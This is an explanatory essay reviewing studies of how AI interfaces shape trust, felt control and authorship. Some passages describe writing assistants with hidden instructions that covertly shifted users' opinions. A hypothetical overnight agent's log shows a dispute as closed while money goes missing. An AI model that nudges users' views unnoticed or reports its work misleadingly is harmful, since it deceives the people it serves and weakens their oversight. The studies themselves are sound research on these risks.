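In a 2020 review of research on trust in AI, Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley sorted AI into three forms. Robotic AI has a body that people can touch. Virtual AI acts on a screen or in a virtual environment, often as a character. Embedded AI sits inside another tool and has no visible form of its own, so people may not know what it is doing. *There's no "I" in HAT*, a paper by Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues on teams of people and AI agents, gives an everyday example of each: the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the paper-clip character Clippy that helped people write documents, and Google Maps.

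Rebensky and colleagues think these categories worked well in the 2000s and 2010s but no longer fit many products. Amazon's Alexa, for example, has a speaker in the room, a voice and many functions in the background. It can unlock a front door or buy things, while Clippy could do little more than format a document. Their users therefore need different knowledge and skills. People may also trust one part of a system and not another. For example, they might let a combat drone fly itself but not fire a missile without approval.

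The categories "tool", "character" and "robot" are useful for describing what a person sees, but they are little help in predicting what could go wrong. To find out whether form matters, researchers have to give people the same advice in different forms.

Researchers have to separate the effects of a human-like look, voice and conversation. A chat window can converse like a person without a face or a voice, while a satnav has a human voice but can't discuss the route. If people trust a talking, smiling character more than a box of text, researchers can't tell from that comparison whether the face, the voice or the wording made the difference.

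### Does a face change how people use advice?

Human-like faces seem to have little effect on what people do. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005. Adding a face explained about 2% of the variation both in how much people said they trusted or liked a system and in how they behaved. More realistic faces raised reported trust slightly but did not change behaviour.

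Later results are mixed. In an investment game, people preferred robots with more realistic faces but did not trust them with more money. Young people relied more on a medical app when it showed a photograph of a young doctor, but older people did not. Users trusted one industrial robot less when it had a face, which they found distracting.

Carter and colleagues tested look and voice separately. They analysed data from 93 students who looked at 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope. The students had to say whether each ship was a warship or a merchant vessel and which way it was heading. An adviser called SAM suggested an answer, which they could accept or replace with their own. SAM was right exactly half the time.

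Half of the students saw SAM pictured as a humanoid robot, in the image that 50 other people had rated the most competent and trustworthy of ten. The rest saw a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The picture made no difference to how much students said they trusted SAM, and no clear difference to how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the students rated the lens as no less human-like than the robot. The robot seemed more human only when 17 other people compared the two pictures directly. Both versions also had a man's name and voice. The experiment shows that a more human-like picture changes little, but a lifelike character that smiles and remembers its user might still have an effect.

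### A voice that signals doubt

The students also heard SAM speak in one of three ways. One version spoke in a monotone. Another raised or lowered its pitch at random, which made it sound more human but conveyed nothing. In the third, its pitch fell on the parts of an answer that were right and rose, as in a question, on the part that was wrong.

Carter and colleagues measured how well students used the advice by calculating d′, which is the z-score of the share of right advice a student accepted minus the z-score of the share of wrong advice the student accepted. A student who accepts equal shares of right and wrong advice scores zero.

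| SAM's voice | Average d′ | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 2.06 | accepting 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong |
| Random pitch | 2.16 | accepting 86% of right advice and 14% of wrong |
| Pitch that signalled doubt | 4.54 | accepting 99% of right advice and 1% of wrong |

The random pitch made SAM seem more human but did not help students use its advice. The informative pitch helped them a lot, and students who heard it also got better with practice.

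All the students knew that SAM worked well in clear weather and badly in fog. It was right about every ship in clear weather, half in haze and none in fog. A student who accepted all its advice in clear weather, rejected it all in fog and tossed a coin in haze would accept 83% of the correct advice and 17% of the incorrect advice, close to the first two groups' results. The reported error rates imply that in haze SAM was right about every near ship and wrong about every distant one. The picture therefore contained everything a student needed to predict SAM's mistakes, but students without the informative voice did not clearly improve over the session. This fits the finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people catch more mistakes when checking is easy.

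Real advisers can't signal their errors this reliably. SAM's pitch rose on every wrong answer because the experimenters knew which answers were wrong. In the earlier experiment with uncrewed vehicles, less precise confidence labels did not make people more accurate. The students who heard the informative pitch had also practised recognising it, so training may explain part of their advantage. If an adviser rated the €4,000 figure as certain, it would say it in a confident voice, which could make the clerk less likely to check.

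Carter and colleagues argue that a human-like feature helps people only if it gives them information they can use to predict the machine's errors. By that argument, a written note such as "unsure of the heading" should work too, though they didn't test one. A voice or gesture may still be quicker to take in when someone's eyes are busy. They cite a study in which a partly automated car showed its uncertainty with a shrugging cartoon figure. Drivers who saw the figure responded faster and relied on the automation more appropriately.

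### When the assistant converses like a colleague

Conversing with an AI may affect how people check its responses more than seeing a face does, because conversation can change what they think they have already dealt with. *Is That Clear?* (2026) tested an assistant that asked users clarifying questions. The researchers planted errors in some of its responses and recorded whether people pointed them out.

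People pointed out the error in 30% of faulty responses when the assistant asked questions and 38% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who were asked questions pointed out only 23% of the errors next to a question, compared with 37% of the others (p = 0.019). Someone who has just answered a question about a point may assume that the assistant took the answer into account. The errors next to questions may also have been harder to spot.

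In the same experiment, when people said they had noticed the specific error, they agreed with the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. When they only suspected that something was wrong, they agreed with it 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had noticed nothing. A vague suspicion was more useful to people watching OpenAI's web agent in the study by Tang and colleagues, since they could stop the agent without saying what was wrong.

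Talkative assistants also tend to justify their answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made decisions about tutoring using AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Adding written reasons led people to follow wrong suggestions more often, while highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect. Neither version had a face or a voice, so written reasons can mislead people even when the AI isn't presented as a character.

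People who oversee AI may want to talk to it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had groups of psychologists and computer scientists check an AI's grading of student tests and then design a better interface. Among other things, the groups wanted to exchange views with the AI. That could make it easier to correct a grading rule, but the workshops didn't test whether it would help them find more errors.

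### The same robot on a screen and in virtual reality

A physical presence could affect people more than a picture does. In *“Good Enough” Agents*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, Rodriguez (2023) compared two versions of a warehouse game with 119 players. Players checked whether each package held the item ordered, using a blurry scanner that let pilot players identify the item about 70% of the time. After the player's first decision, a robot sounded an alarm if it classified the package as wrong, and the player could then decide again. Each player worked with four robots, which were right about 100%, 92%, 75% and 50% of the time.

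Sixty people played on an ordinary screen with a mouse. The other 59 played in virtual reality, where they stood near the robot and moved trays with their hands. The robot was virtual in both versions, so the experiment tested the effect of feeling that you share a space with a robot and couldn't show how people respond to a real one.

Rodriguez concludes that embodiment helped people match their trust to each robot's reliability, but the result depends on an odd measure. Players deferred when they followed the robot within two seconds without using the scanner, and their trust counted as perfect when the share of packages on which they deferred equalled the robot's reliability. A player who deferred on 12 of 24 packages to the robot that was right half the time would get a perfect score, although that robot's advice was worthless. Screen players rarely deferred to any robot, so deferring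 more often would improve their scores even if they judged the robots no better.

The other results show little sign of better judgement. Players in virtual reality were no better at ranking the four robots by reliability, and their final decisions matched the robots' advice about as often overall. Deferral seemed to rise more over time in virtual reality, but this could be chance (p = 0.07). If the increase is real, people checked less often, which is risky with every robot except the perfect one.

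The two groups also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the robot. Rodriguez recruited them through separate advertisements, and most of the virtual-reality players owned a headset, while few of the others did. Moving trays by hand in virtual reality was more tiring and made players feel more rushed, which might lead them to defer. On a screen, the game recorded scanner use when players clicked to open the scanner, but in virtual reality it did so only when the scanner was near the centre of their view, so it could have missed some glances.

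### Tools, agents and magic in co-writing

Even when a program has no body, buttons and sliders suggest a tool, and a chat window suggests a partner. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) examined 12 commercial AI writing systems and found tool-like features in ten and agent-like features in seven. Nine had features that suggested magic, such as wands, sparkles and a single button that did everything.

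They then built one version of each kind and tested them with 18 writers, half of them professionals. All three versions used the same language model to add about 100 words to the writer's text on request. "Autowrite" had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity. "Wordsworth" had a chat window and a robot icon, and its text appeared letter by letter as if someone were typing. "Magic Quill" had one sparkling button. Each writer used one version for 15 minutes, then gave an interview.

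Autowrite's menus and sliders did nothing, but five of the six writers who used it treated them as important means of control. One said that being able to change the settings made users more confident about the text. The sixth writer noticed that turning down the verbosity and creativity had little effect. The other five felt in control of the text's style, but the sliders gave them no effective control over it. Sterz and colleagues would call such sliders pseudo-options.

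The writers did have real control in other ways. They could delete or rewrite anything, so several felt in charge whichever version they used. Others felt they steered the AI through the text they had already written, and they did, because the model continued from that text.

The agent-like version seems to have drawn writers' attention to who supplied the ideas. One writer who used it called the work a cooperation because some ideas "definitely come from the AI". Carrera and colleagues suggest that a chat window leads people to expect a discussion about plot and character, even though Wordsworth could only add text. But one of the four writers they quote on this point had used the tool-like version. With six people per version, differences between individuals could also easily be mistaken for effects of the interface. The researchers report little that was specific to the magic-like version.

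These interviews show how people talk about control and ownership, but not whether they accept worse text. The experimenters could have tested that by planting a contradiction in the story and counting how many writers in each group caught it.

### Does a visible character mark a boundary?

Some designers want AI to look like a tool because critics worry that people will overtrust human-like AI. But it is also reasonable to argue that AI should look like a character, because a character shows people that something other than themselves is acting and gives them something to question or dismiss. People may not notice AI that is embedded in other software. For example, if an AI enters €4,000 in a payment field, a clerk may assume the accounting program calculated it from the order, and so never ask how the AI arrived at it.

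The evidence for this argument is thin. The writer who credited Wordsworth with ideas fits it, but users of the other two versions also knew that an AI was adding text. The farming trial gives some reason for doubt, because the analysts knew they were working with an agent, yet few mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. People can know that another party is present and still overlook its influence. But the trial did not include an embedded version, which people might have noticed even less.

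An interface can also show where the AI's work begins and ends without giving the AI a face. The accounting program could shade the payment field and label it "Proposed by AI". The clerk would then know where the figure came from, and the label wouldn't suggest that a competent colleague had worked it out. This seems preferable for routine work, because the experiments give little reason to expect that a face would help anyone catch a mistake.

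A character can also mislead people about what they are switching off. Alexa's voice is only one part of a system with many background functions. If the clerk closes the character's window, the rule that settles small differences overnight might keep running. An off switch would have to stop such background functions too, or show which ones were still running.

Neither Carter's students nor Rodriguez's players could switch off their adviser, so their results don't show whether people hesitate to do so. Both groups also used it for only one session. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year may find it much harder to overrule or switch off than a student who has just started using SAM, even if both say they trust their AI equally.

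## Can people feel in control of a machine when they are not?

In the co-writing experiment by Carrera and colleagues, most of the writers given sliders felt they controlled the text's style, although the sliders did nothing. In other experiments, people made a similar mistake about whether they had moved their own finger. These results help show when felt control is a reliable sign of effective control.

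### How the feeling arises

The best-known explanation of felt control is the comparison model, in which the brain predicts the result of an action and compares it with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the result. For example, someone who moves a mouse left expects the pointer to go left, and thinks about who is controlling it only if it lags or jumps.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes later theories in which the feeling of control also depends on other evidence, such as how well the task went and what the person knows about the machine. People rely more on whichever evidence is clearer at the time, and they may work out who caused something only after it has happened. In all these theories, people infer from evidence that they are in control, so a machine that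 changes the evidence can make them feel in control when they are not.

### Two ways to measure it

Researchers usually ask people to rate an action, for example from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). The answers depend on what else people experience in the same experiment. *Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025) tested electrical muscle stimulation, in which a current through the skin makes a muscle contract. Participants gave it lower ratings than people in an earlier study had. Tanaka and colleagues think this is because their participants compared it only with unforced movements.

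The second measure is intentional binding, in which the time between an action and its effect seems shorter than it was. In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) had 48 people press a switch that sounded a tone 250 milliseconds later. They watched a fast clock hand and reported where it was when they pressed the switch or heard the tone. They placed the press 36 milliseconds later than when no tone followed it, and the tone 86 milliseconds earlier than when it played without a press. The gap therefore seemed to shrink to 250 − 36 − 86 = 128 milliseconds.

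| What came before the tone | First event seemed later by | Tone seemed earlier by | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person pressed the switch | 36 ms | 86 ms | 128 ms |
| Muscle stimulation made the finger press it | 13 ms | 57 ms | 180 ms |
| The person felt a tingle but did not move | 15 ms | 72 ms | 163 ms |

In the last row, the gap shrank considerably although nobody had done anything, which is a problem for treating binding as a measure of felt control. Nagai and colleagues argue that the shift in the first event still distinguishes voluntary presses, since it was statistically significant only for those. But the shift for forced presses only just missed significance (p = 0.0503), and finding a significant shift for one kind of press but not the other does not show that the two differ.

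Other researchers doubt that intention has much to do with binding. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) concludes that binding comes from combining sensations and predicting when things will happen. A 2019 experiment, covered in FORRT's replication database under *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, found equally strong binding with and without an intentional action. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) repeated that experiment in *Intentional binding* and found stronger binding when people acted themselves. Intention may therefore contribute to binding, even if it does not explain the whole effect.

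Binding is also a poor guide to any one person's experience. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another showed a shift in the opposite direction for the action or its effect. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports that binding was associated with felt control when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. Ratings seem the better measure for AI interfaces, despite their faults.

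### When the machine takes over a decision

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise watched an aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to carry it out. Participants did all three steps, the last two, only the last, or none, and the automation did the rest.

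Each time the automation took over another step, people gave lower ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre and judged the delay before its result to be longer. Berberian and colleagues correlated the two measures for each person across the four levels of automation and found an average correlation of −0.84. This is weaker support for binding than it looks, because any two things that change steadily with automation will correlate closely across four points.

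The condition in which people only pressed the button resembles an approval prompt. People used the same button to turn the aircraft in every condition that had one, but they felt less responsible for the manoeuvre when the automation had chosen the heading. In this experiment, people's sense of control was a fairly good guide to how much of the work they had done. Berberian and colleagues did not test whether people who felt less in control would handle a failure worse.

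### When the machine improves the result

People can still feel in control when a computer does much of the work, as long as they keep moving and the results are good. Ueda and colleagues had 60 people use a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. Without their knowledge, a computer reduced their errors by a fixed percentage or, in some conditions, increased them. At a 90% reduction, a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off centre appeared 10 pixels off. At 100%, the cursor followed the target perfectly whatever the person did.

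| Change in error | How far the cursor shifts if the person's aim shifts by 10 pixels | Felt control compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 66% larger | 16.6 pixels | Lower |
| 33% larger | 13.3 pixels | No clear difference |
| 33% smaller | 6.7 pixels | Higher |
| 66% smaller | 3.4 pixels | No clear difference |
| 80% to 90% smaller | 2 to 1 pixels | No clear difference |
| 95% smaller | 0.5 pixels | Lower |
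| 100% smaller | 0 pixels | Lower |

People felt about as much in control when their movements had a tenth of the normal effect as when they had the full effect. They felt less in control when the computer made their errors 66% larger, even though each movement then had more effect than normal. Over most of this range, people's sense of control followed the quality of the result more closely than their influence on it.

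As the help increased, people's own joystick movements strayed further from the target. They couldn't see this because the screen showed only the corrected cursor. If the help had stopped suddenly, a person who felt fully in control might have been well off target, though Ueda and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that letting operators contribute a little may be enough to keep them feeling in control, and may even help prevent the out-of-the-loop problem. The second claim seems doubtful, because someone who supplies a tenth of the steering but feels in control of all of it has little reason to notice that their skill or attention has slipped.

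Ueda and colleagues review earlier experiments that also found hidden help makes people feel more in control. In one from 2015, people used two keys to move a dot into a square as quickly as possible. In some trials, the computer ignored any key press that would have moved the dot away from the square. People performed better and felt more in control in those trials, even though some of their key presses had no effect. A 2017 experiment found the same increase in felt control even when people knew about the help, so telling users that a system assists them may not prevent this increase.

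*Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (2022) found that people felt more in control of an automated object if it also responded to their actions in a way that didn't affect the task. A designer could use this to make an automated system more pleasant to supervise, but users would feel more in control without being any better able to prevent a failure.

Berberian's participants could see the automation take over whole steps. The people with joysticks or keys kept acting throughout, and the machine helped them towards their own goal. Helping people do what they are already trying to do seems to matter in cars too. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (2021) tested a system that slowed the car more sharply when drivers were already braking to avoid a collision. The drivers drove more safely and still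 felt in control.

### A finger that moves early

Researchers can use muscle stimulation to test whether people can feel that they made a movement a machine started. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) attached electrodes to the forearms of 12 people and asked them to tap a touchscreen with their ring finger as soon as a target appeared. In each trial, a pulse bent the finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after.

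When the pulse came at almost the same time as the target, people gave an average rating of 1.25 out of 7, meaning that they felt they had not made the tap. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, close to their normal reaction time, the average was 6.81, but the stimulation no longer saved any time. At some delays in between, the machine moved the finger first and people still largely felt that they had done it. Taps up to 80 milliseconds faster than normal averaged 5.13, while taps 160 milliseconds faster averaged 1.89.

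Kasahara and colleagues recommend sending the pulse 160 milliseconds after the target, so that the finger taps the screen at about 200 milliseconds instead of 280. They chose this 80-millisecond gain because felt control is then roughly halfway between its lowest and highest values, which means people still lose some of the feeling.

Some people who gave the top rating believed that there had been no stimulation in that trial, although in many such trials the stimulation had moved the finger before they did. This fits the comparison model, because by then the person has decided to tap and expects the finger to move, and it moves only slightly early. In a second experiment, another 12 people sometimes relaxed and let the machine tap for them with the same timing. Their average rating was only 1.1, so the machine could not create a feeling of control in people who did not intend to tap.

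The gain is probably smaller than 80 milliseconds. *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first experiment with more precise equipment and found a gain of 40 milliseconds. *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found an average gain of 46.8 milliseconds, but it varied between people, so a device set for the average person would move some users too early for them to feel in control.

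People may also learn more from a movement that feels like their own. After training with pulses that gave the 40-millisecond gain, people reacted about 8 milliseconds faster without the device. They did not improve after training with much earlier pulses or pulses that came after their own reaction. But the three kinds of training also differed in how closely the pulse matched a natural movement, so the feeling of control may not have caused the improvement.

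### When the machine chooses the wrong answer

The tapping experiments gave people only one thing to do, so the machine could not go against their wishes. In *Whose Touch is This?*, Tajima and colleagues (2022) gave 15 people a choice. A screen showed the words "red" and "blue", each in the other's colour, and people used their left or right hand to touch the one that matched an instruction. The stimulation moved a finger on the correct or wrong side between 100 and 600 milliseconds after the words appeared. People took about 516 milliseconds to answer unaided.

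If the person and the machine touched different sides, people could generally tell which had acted first. If only one side registered a touch, Tajima and colleagues assumed that the person and the machine had both chosen it. In these trials, people were more likely to feel that they had made the touch if the answer was correct, even when the stimulation came at the same moment. This suggests that people take credit for a machine's successes and blame it for its mistakes.

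But some of the people who denied making a wrong touch may have been right. A person might have intended to touch the correct side, but the machine touched the wrong one first and the screen immediately showed that the answer was wrong. If the person then kept their other hand still, the researchers would have counted this as agreement. The experiment is better evidence that open disagreement helps people recognise what the machine did.

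### Pushing on the same wheel

Haptic shared control makes it easy for people to feel when a machine is steering against them. The person and a motor both push on the same steering wheel or stick, and the vehicle follows the combined force. Suppose a motor turns the wheel left with a torque of 2 newton-metres to keep the car in its lane, while the driver turns it right with 3 to avoid a cyclist. The wheel moves right, and the driver feels the motor's resistance. If the motor applied 5 instead, the car would go left despite the driver's effort. The driver's control depends on how strongly the motor can push and how quickly the driver can overpower it or switch it off.

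This arrangement should keep drivers more involved than a car that steers itself, since their hands stay on the wheel and they can feel each correction. But a driver can hold the wheel loosely and let the motor steer. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, cite studies in which guidance through the wheel improved distracted drivers' performance. They tested 18 people in a driving simulator with no guidance, with fixed guidance and with guidance that adjusted to the driver's forearm muscle activity.

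Drivers who perform better when the guidance is right may still fail to resist it when it is wrong. Distracted drivers need the most help, but they are also the least likely to notice that the motor is steering towards a hazard. A strong motor protects them from their own mistakes but is harder to override when it steers the wrong way. A weaker motor leaves the final choice with them but may not help enough when they are looking at a phone.

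The wheel's resistance can be tiring, and a designer could remove it by having the car correct its path without moving the wheel. That would probably feel smoother, but drivers would lose the signal that the car was steering in a way they didn't intend.

### Devices that act on the brain

People can still feel largely in control when a device stimulates their brain, as long as they make the movement themselves. Tanaka and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement. The pulse was too weak to move the hand or cause any sensation in it, but it was meant to make brain cells in that area respond more readily when the person decided to press a key. The 12 participants felt almost as much in control as when the pulse went to an unrelated area, and much more than when muscle stimulation moved their finger.

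However, the pulse may have done very little. The main analysis showed no clear difference in reaction time, and a second analysis suggested that reactions were about 8 milliseconds faster. With so small an effect, people may have felt in control because they were still in control. Muscle stimulation can speed up reactions more, but once it arrives, the user can't stop the muscle from contracting.

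A brain-computer interface works in the other direction, turning brain activity into a command, for example to move a cursor for someone who is paralysed. The signals are noisy, so the software must estimate what the person wants, and it may also steer the cursor towards the most likely target. If the joystick results apply here, users would feel in control even when the software did most of the steering, as long as the cursor went where they wanted. They might notice how little they contributed only when they wanted an unusual target.

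Adaptive stimulators are implants that sense brain activity and adjust their own stimulation. Users do nothing to trigger an adjustment, so they have no expected result to compare with what happens. If their tremor or mood improves, they may not be able to tell whether the cause was the device, their own effort or an ordinary good day. A record of when the stimulation changed could help them find out, but a doctor would learn little about what the device did by asking how much in control they feel.

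### When is felt control a useful signal?

Felt control is most useful when it drops, because the drop can warn people that something is wrong. A driver who feels that the car isn't responding as usual has a good reason to slow down and find out why. The warning can be false, as it was for the joystick users whose movements had more effect than normal, but an unnecessary check usually does much less harm than a missed fault.

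A strong feeling of control is unreliable evidence that people are in control. It is least reliable when a machine corrects people's errors without telling them, the results are good and the machine usually does what they would have wanted. A good assistant meets all three conditions most of the time, so its users can feel in control until it fails or starts to do something they don't want.

An employer can check how much an operator depends on software by having them work without it. Suppose a crane operator rates their feeling of control 6 out of 7 both with and without software that stops the load from swinging, but the load lands 5 centimetres from its mark with the software and 60 centimetres without it. The employer could discover this dependence from a few practice lifts without the software, but not from the ratings.

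An interface could also show the correction as it happens. Ueda and colleagues recorded where the joystick alone would have put the cursor, but did not show this to participants. A faint second cursor at that position could show users how much of the result was their own. Watching it would take some attention and might make the work less satisfying, so it would suit training better than a busy shift.

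Most of these experiments concern movements that last a few seconds at most, so they may not apply directly to a clerk whose agent works overnight. But the clerk, like the participants, compares the result they wanted with the one they see. The clerk wanted the invoice dispute settled, and the log shows it as closed, so they have no reason to feel that anything is out of control until the supplier calls about the missing €800.

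## What changes when people take the AI's contribution for their own?

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can become part of a person's mind, much as a memory is. If they are right, people who treat an AI's ideas as their own may not be making a mistake. But people tend to give their own opinions more weight than other people's advice, so whether they can still tell the AI's ideas from their own matters for control.

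### Otto's notebook

In Clark and Chalmers's example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

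They list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what it says.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

They were unsure whether the last one is necessary.

The main objection, from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. On this view, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and he forms a belief about where the museum is when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers think this adds a pointless step to the explanation, since Otto relies on the notebook as constantly as Inga relies on her memory. Whichever side is right, Otto automatically accepts what he reads in the notebook, and that matters more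 than the dispute for whether people stay in control.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine a second Otto, who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and walks there with no more doubt than the first Otto has. If he began to question each entry, the notebook would count less clearly as part of his mind. So while people are using a tool that fully meets these conditions, they are unlikely to catch its errors. Inga can misremember an address too, but a friend could proofread Otto's notebook once a month, a remedy she lacks.

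An AI assistant also resembles Otto's memory less than his notebook does, because Otto wrote the entries himself, whereas an assistant produces sentences its user has never considered. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. Accepting an entry automatically is reasonable after checking it once, but riskier if nobody has ever checked it.

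### Forgetting whose idea it was

People often forget which ideas came from an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said where they thought each idea and sentence had come from.

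| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% | 85 |
| AI | Person | 38% | 79% | 80 |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% | 79 |

When people put the AI's idea into their own words, they later claimed it as their own 62% of the time. Their confidence was only five points lower than for ideas that really were theirs, and they were slightly more confident when they were wrong. A clerk who takes the figure of €4,000 from an AI but writes the letter themselves is in this position.

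The test showed people only the sentences, so some probably guessed the source of an idea from the writing style. More than half mentioned using style as a clue. This would explain why they did worst when the idea and the sentence had different sources. They also made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. The experiment therefore shows that people lose track of sources, but not that they always take the credit. It also didn't test whether people check an idea less once they think it is theirs.

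### Signing a text that feels like the AI's

People can also publicly claim a text they know they didn't write. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, made one by editing up to 30 words of an AI's draft, picked one from three AI drafts, and were given one that the AI had written. They posted the cards on a website and filled in the author's name. Most felt that the three AI-written postcards belonged more to the AI than to them, but only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author on each one.

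These people knew who wrote the postcards. Some compared the AI to a human ghostwriter, and 17 of the 30 thought that labelling AI text should not be compulsory. But people can later forget how a text they signed was produced. A clerk who signs a letter written by an AI today may find it in the file next year and take it as evidence of their own reasoning.

The feeling that something is one's own, which psychologists call psychological ownership, is also a poor guide to how much a person contributed. In Draxler and colleagues' experiment, people felt more in control when they edited a draft than when they just received one, but their sense of ownership was not clearly stronger. In *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026), an AI built apps to help 240 people change a habit, such as walking too little. People felt more ownership of an app if the AI had used information about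 their interests. Being able to revise the app had no detectable effect on ownership, and people who made more revisions felt less of it. They may have kept revising because they disliked the result, but the experiment suggests that people can feel a product is theirs because it suits them rather than because they shaped it.

### Suggestions that shift opinions

Writing suggestions can change what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side.

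Writing with an assistant that favoured social media roughly doubled the odds that a sentence praised social media. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had used this assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. These shifts in opinion were small (d of about 0.2) and may not last, since the survey came straight after the writing. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

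For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions from that experiment and interviewed 19 other people while replaying their writing to them. A suggestion typically arrived before the writer had finished thinking. Writers then switched from working out what they thought to judging whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort. One person had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong".

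Rejecting a suggestion did not always remove its influence. Some people argued against it, and so wrote about a topic the AI had chosen. The writers felt in control because they could change or delete any sentence, but Bhat and colleagues point out that they could not choose which ideas the AI showed them.

### The same words in a sentence and in a message

People can reject a suggestion because of its source only if they notice that it came from somewhere else. Suppose the clerk types "We will pay" and the program adds, in grey, "€4,000 for the 100 chairs delivered". The clerk reads this as a draft of their own sentence, so they naturally ask whether it sounds right. When they press a key, the grey words turn black and look the same as the words the clerk typed.

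In a chat window, the same words might appear as "I suggest you pay €4,000 for the 100 chairs delivered", which presents them as the AI's claim and not the clerk's own. The clerk can ask how the AI knows that the supplier delivered only 100 chairs, and has to copy the figure into the letter to use it. This gives the clerk another chance to think of the second site, though a busy clerk may well copy the figure without asking.

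*Dead Cognitions* (2026) makes the stronger claim that people who think they reached a conclusion themselves keep no critical distance from it. This goes too far, since people check their own sums and change their minds. A visible boundary doesn't guarantee critical distance either, since about half of the analysts in the farming trial felt that the final recommendation was more theirs than the agent's.

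*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to a direct comparison, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University. In the experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some received inline suggestions in favour of the tests, while others read a list of the AI's arguments before they began. The suggestions shifted opinions more than the list did. Compared with people who wrote without help, those who received suggestions shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions.

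This fits the idea that words have more effect when they appear inside a person's own sentence. But the suggestions also appeared during the writing, while the list appeared before it, so timing could explain some of the difference. A better test would show the same words at the same moment, either inline or in a separate window.

A second experiment counts against a simple version of the mechanism. The researchers warned some people about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Knowing that a suggestion comes from a biased source is therefore not enough, and people may also need time to form their own view before they see the suggestion.

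### An avatar that continues what its user says

A system could make its contribution even harder to distinguish from its user's by speaking in the user's own voice. *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes ProxyMe, a virtual-reality prototype in which a person talks to a virtual character through an avatar. The system transcribes what the person says, has a language model extend or reword it, and plays the result through the avatar in a copy of the person's voice. ProxyMe might help people who struggle with public speaking.

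No one has yet tested how users respond. The planned experiment will compare a cloned voice with a robotic one, and have the avatar repeat the user's point, improve it or argue for the opposite conclusion. The opposing argument will be the most informative about control, because it will show whether people disown words they disagree with when they hear them in their own voice.

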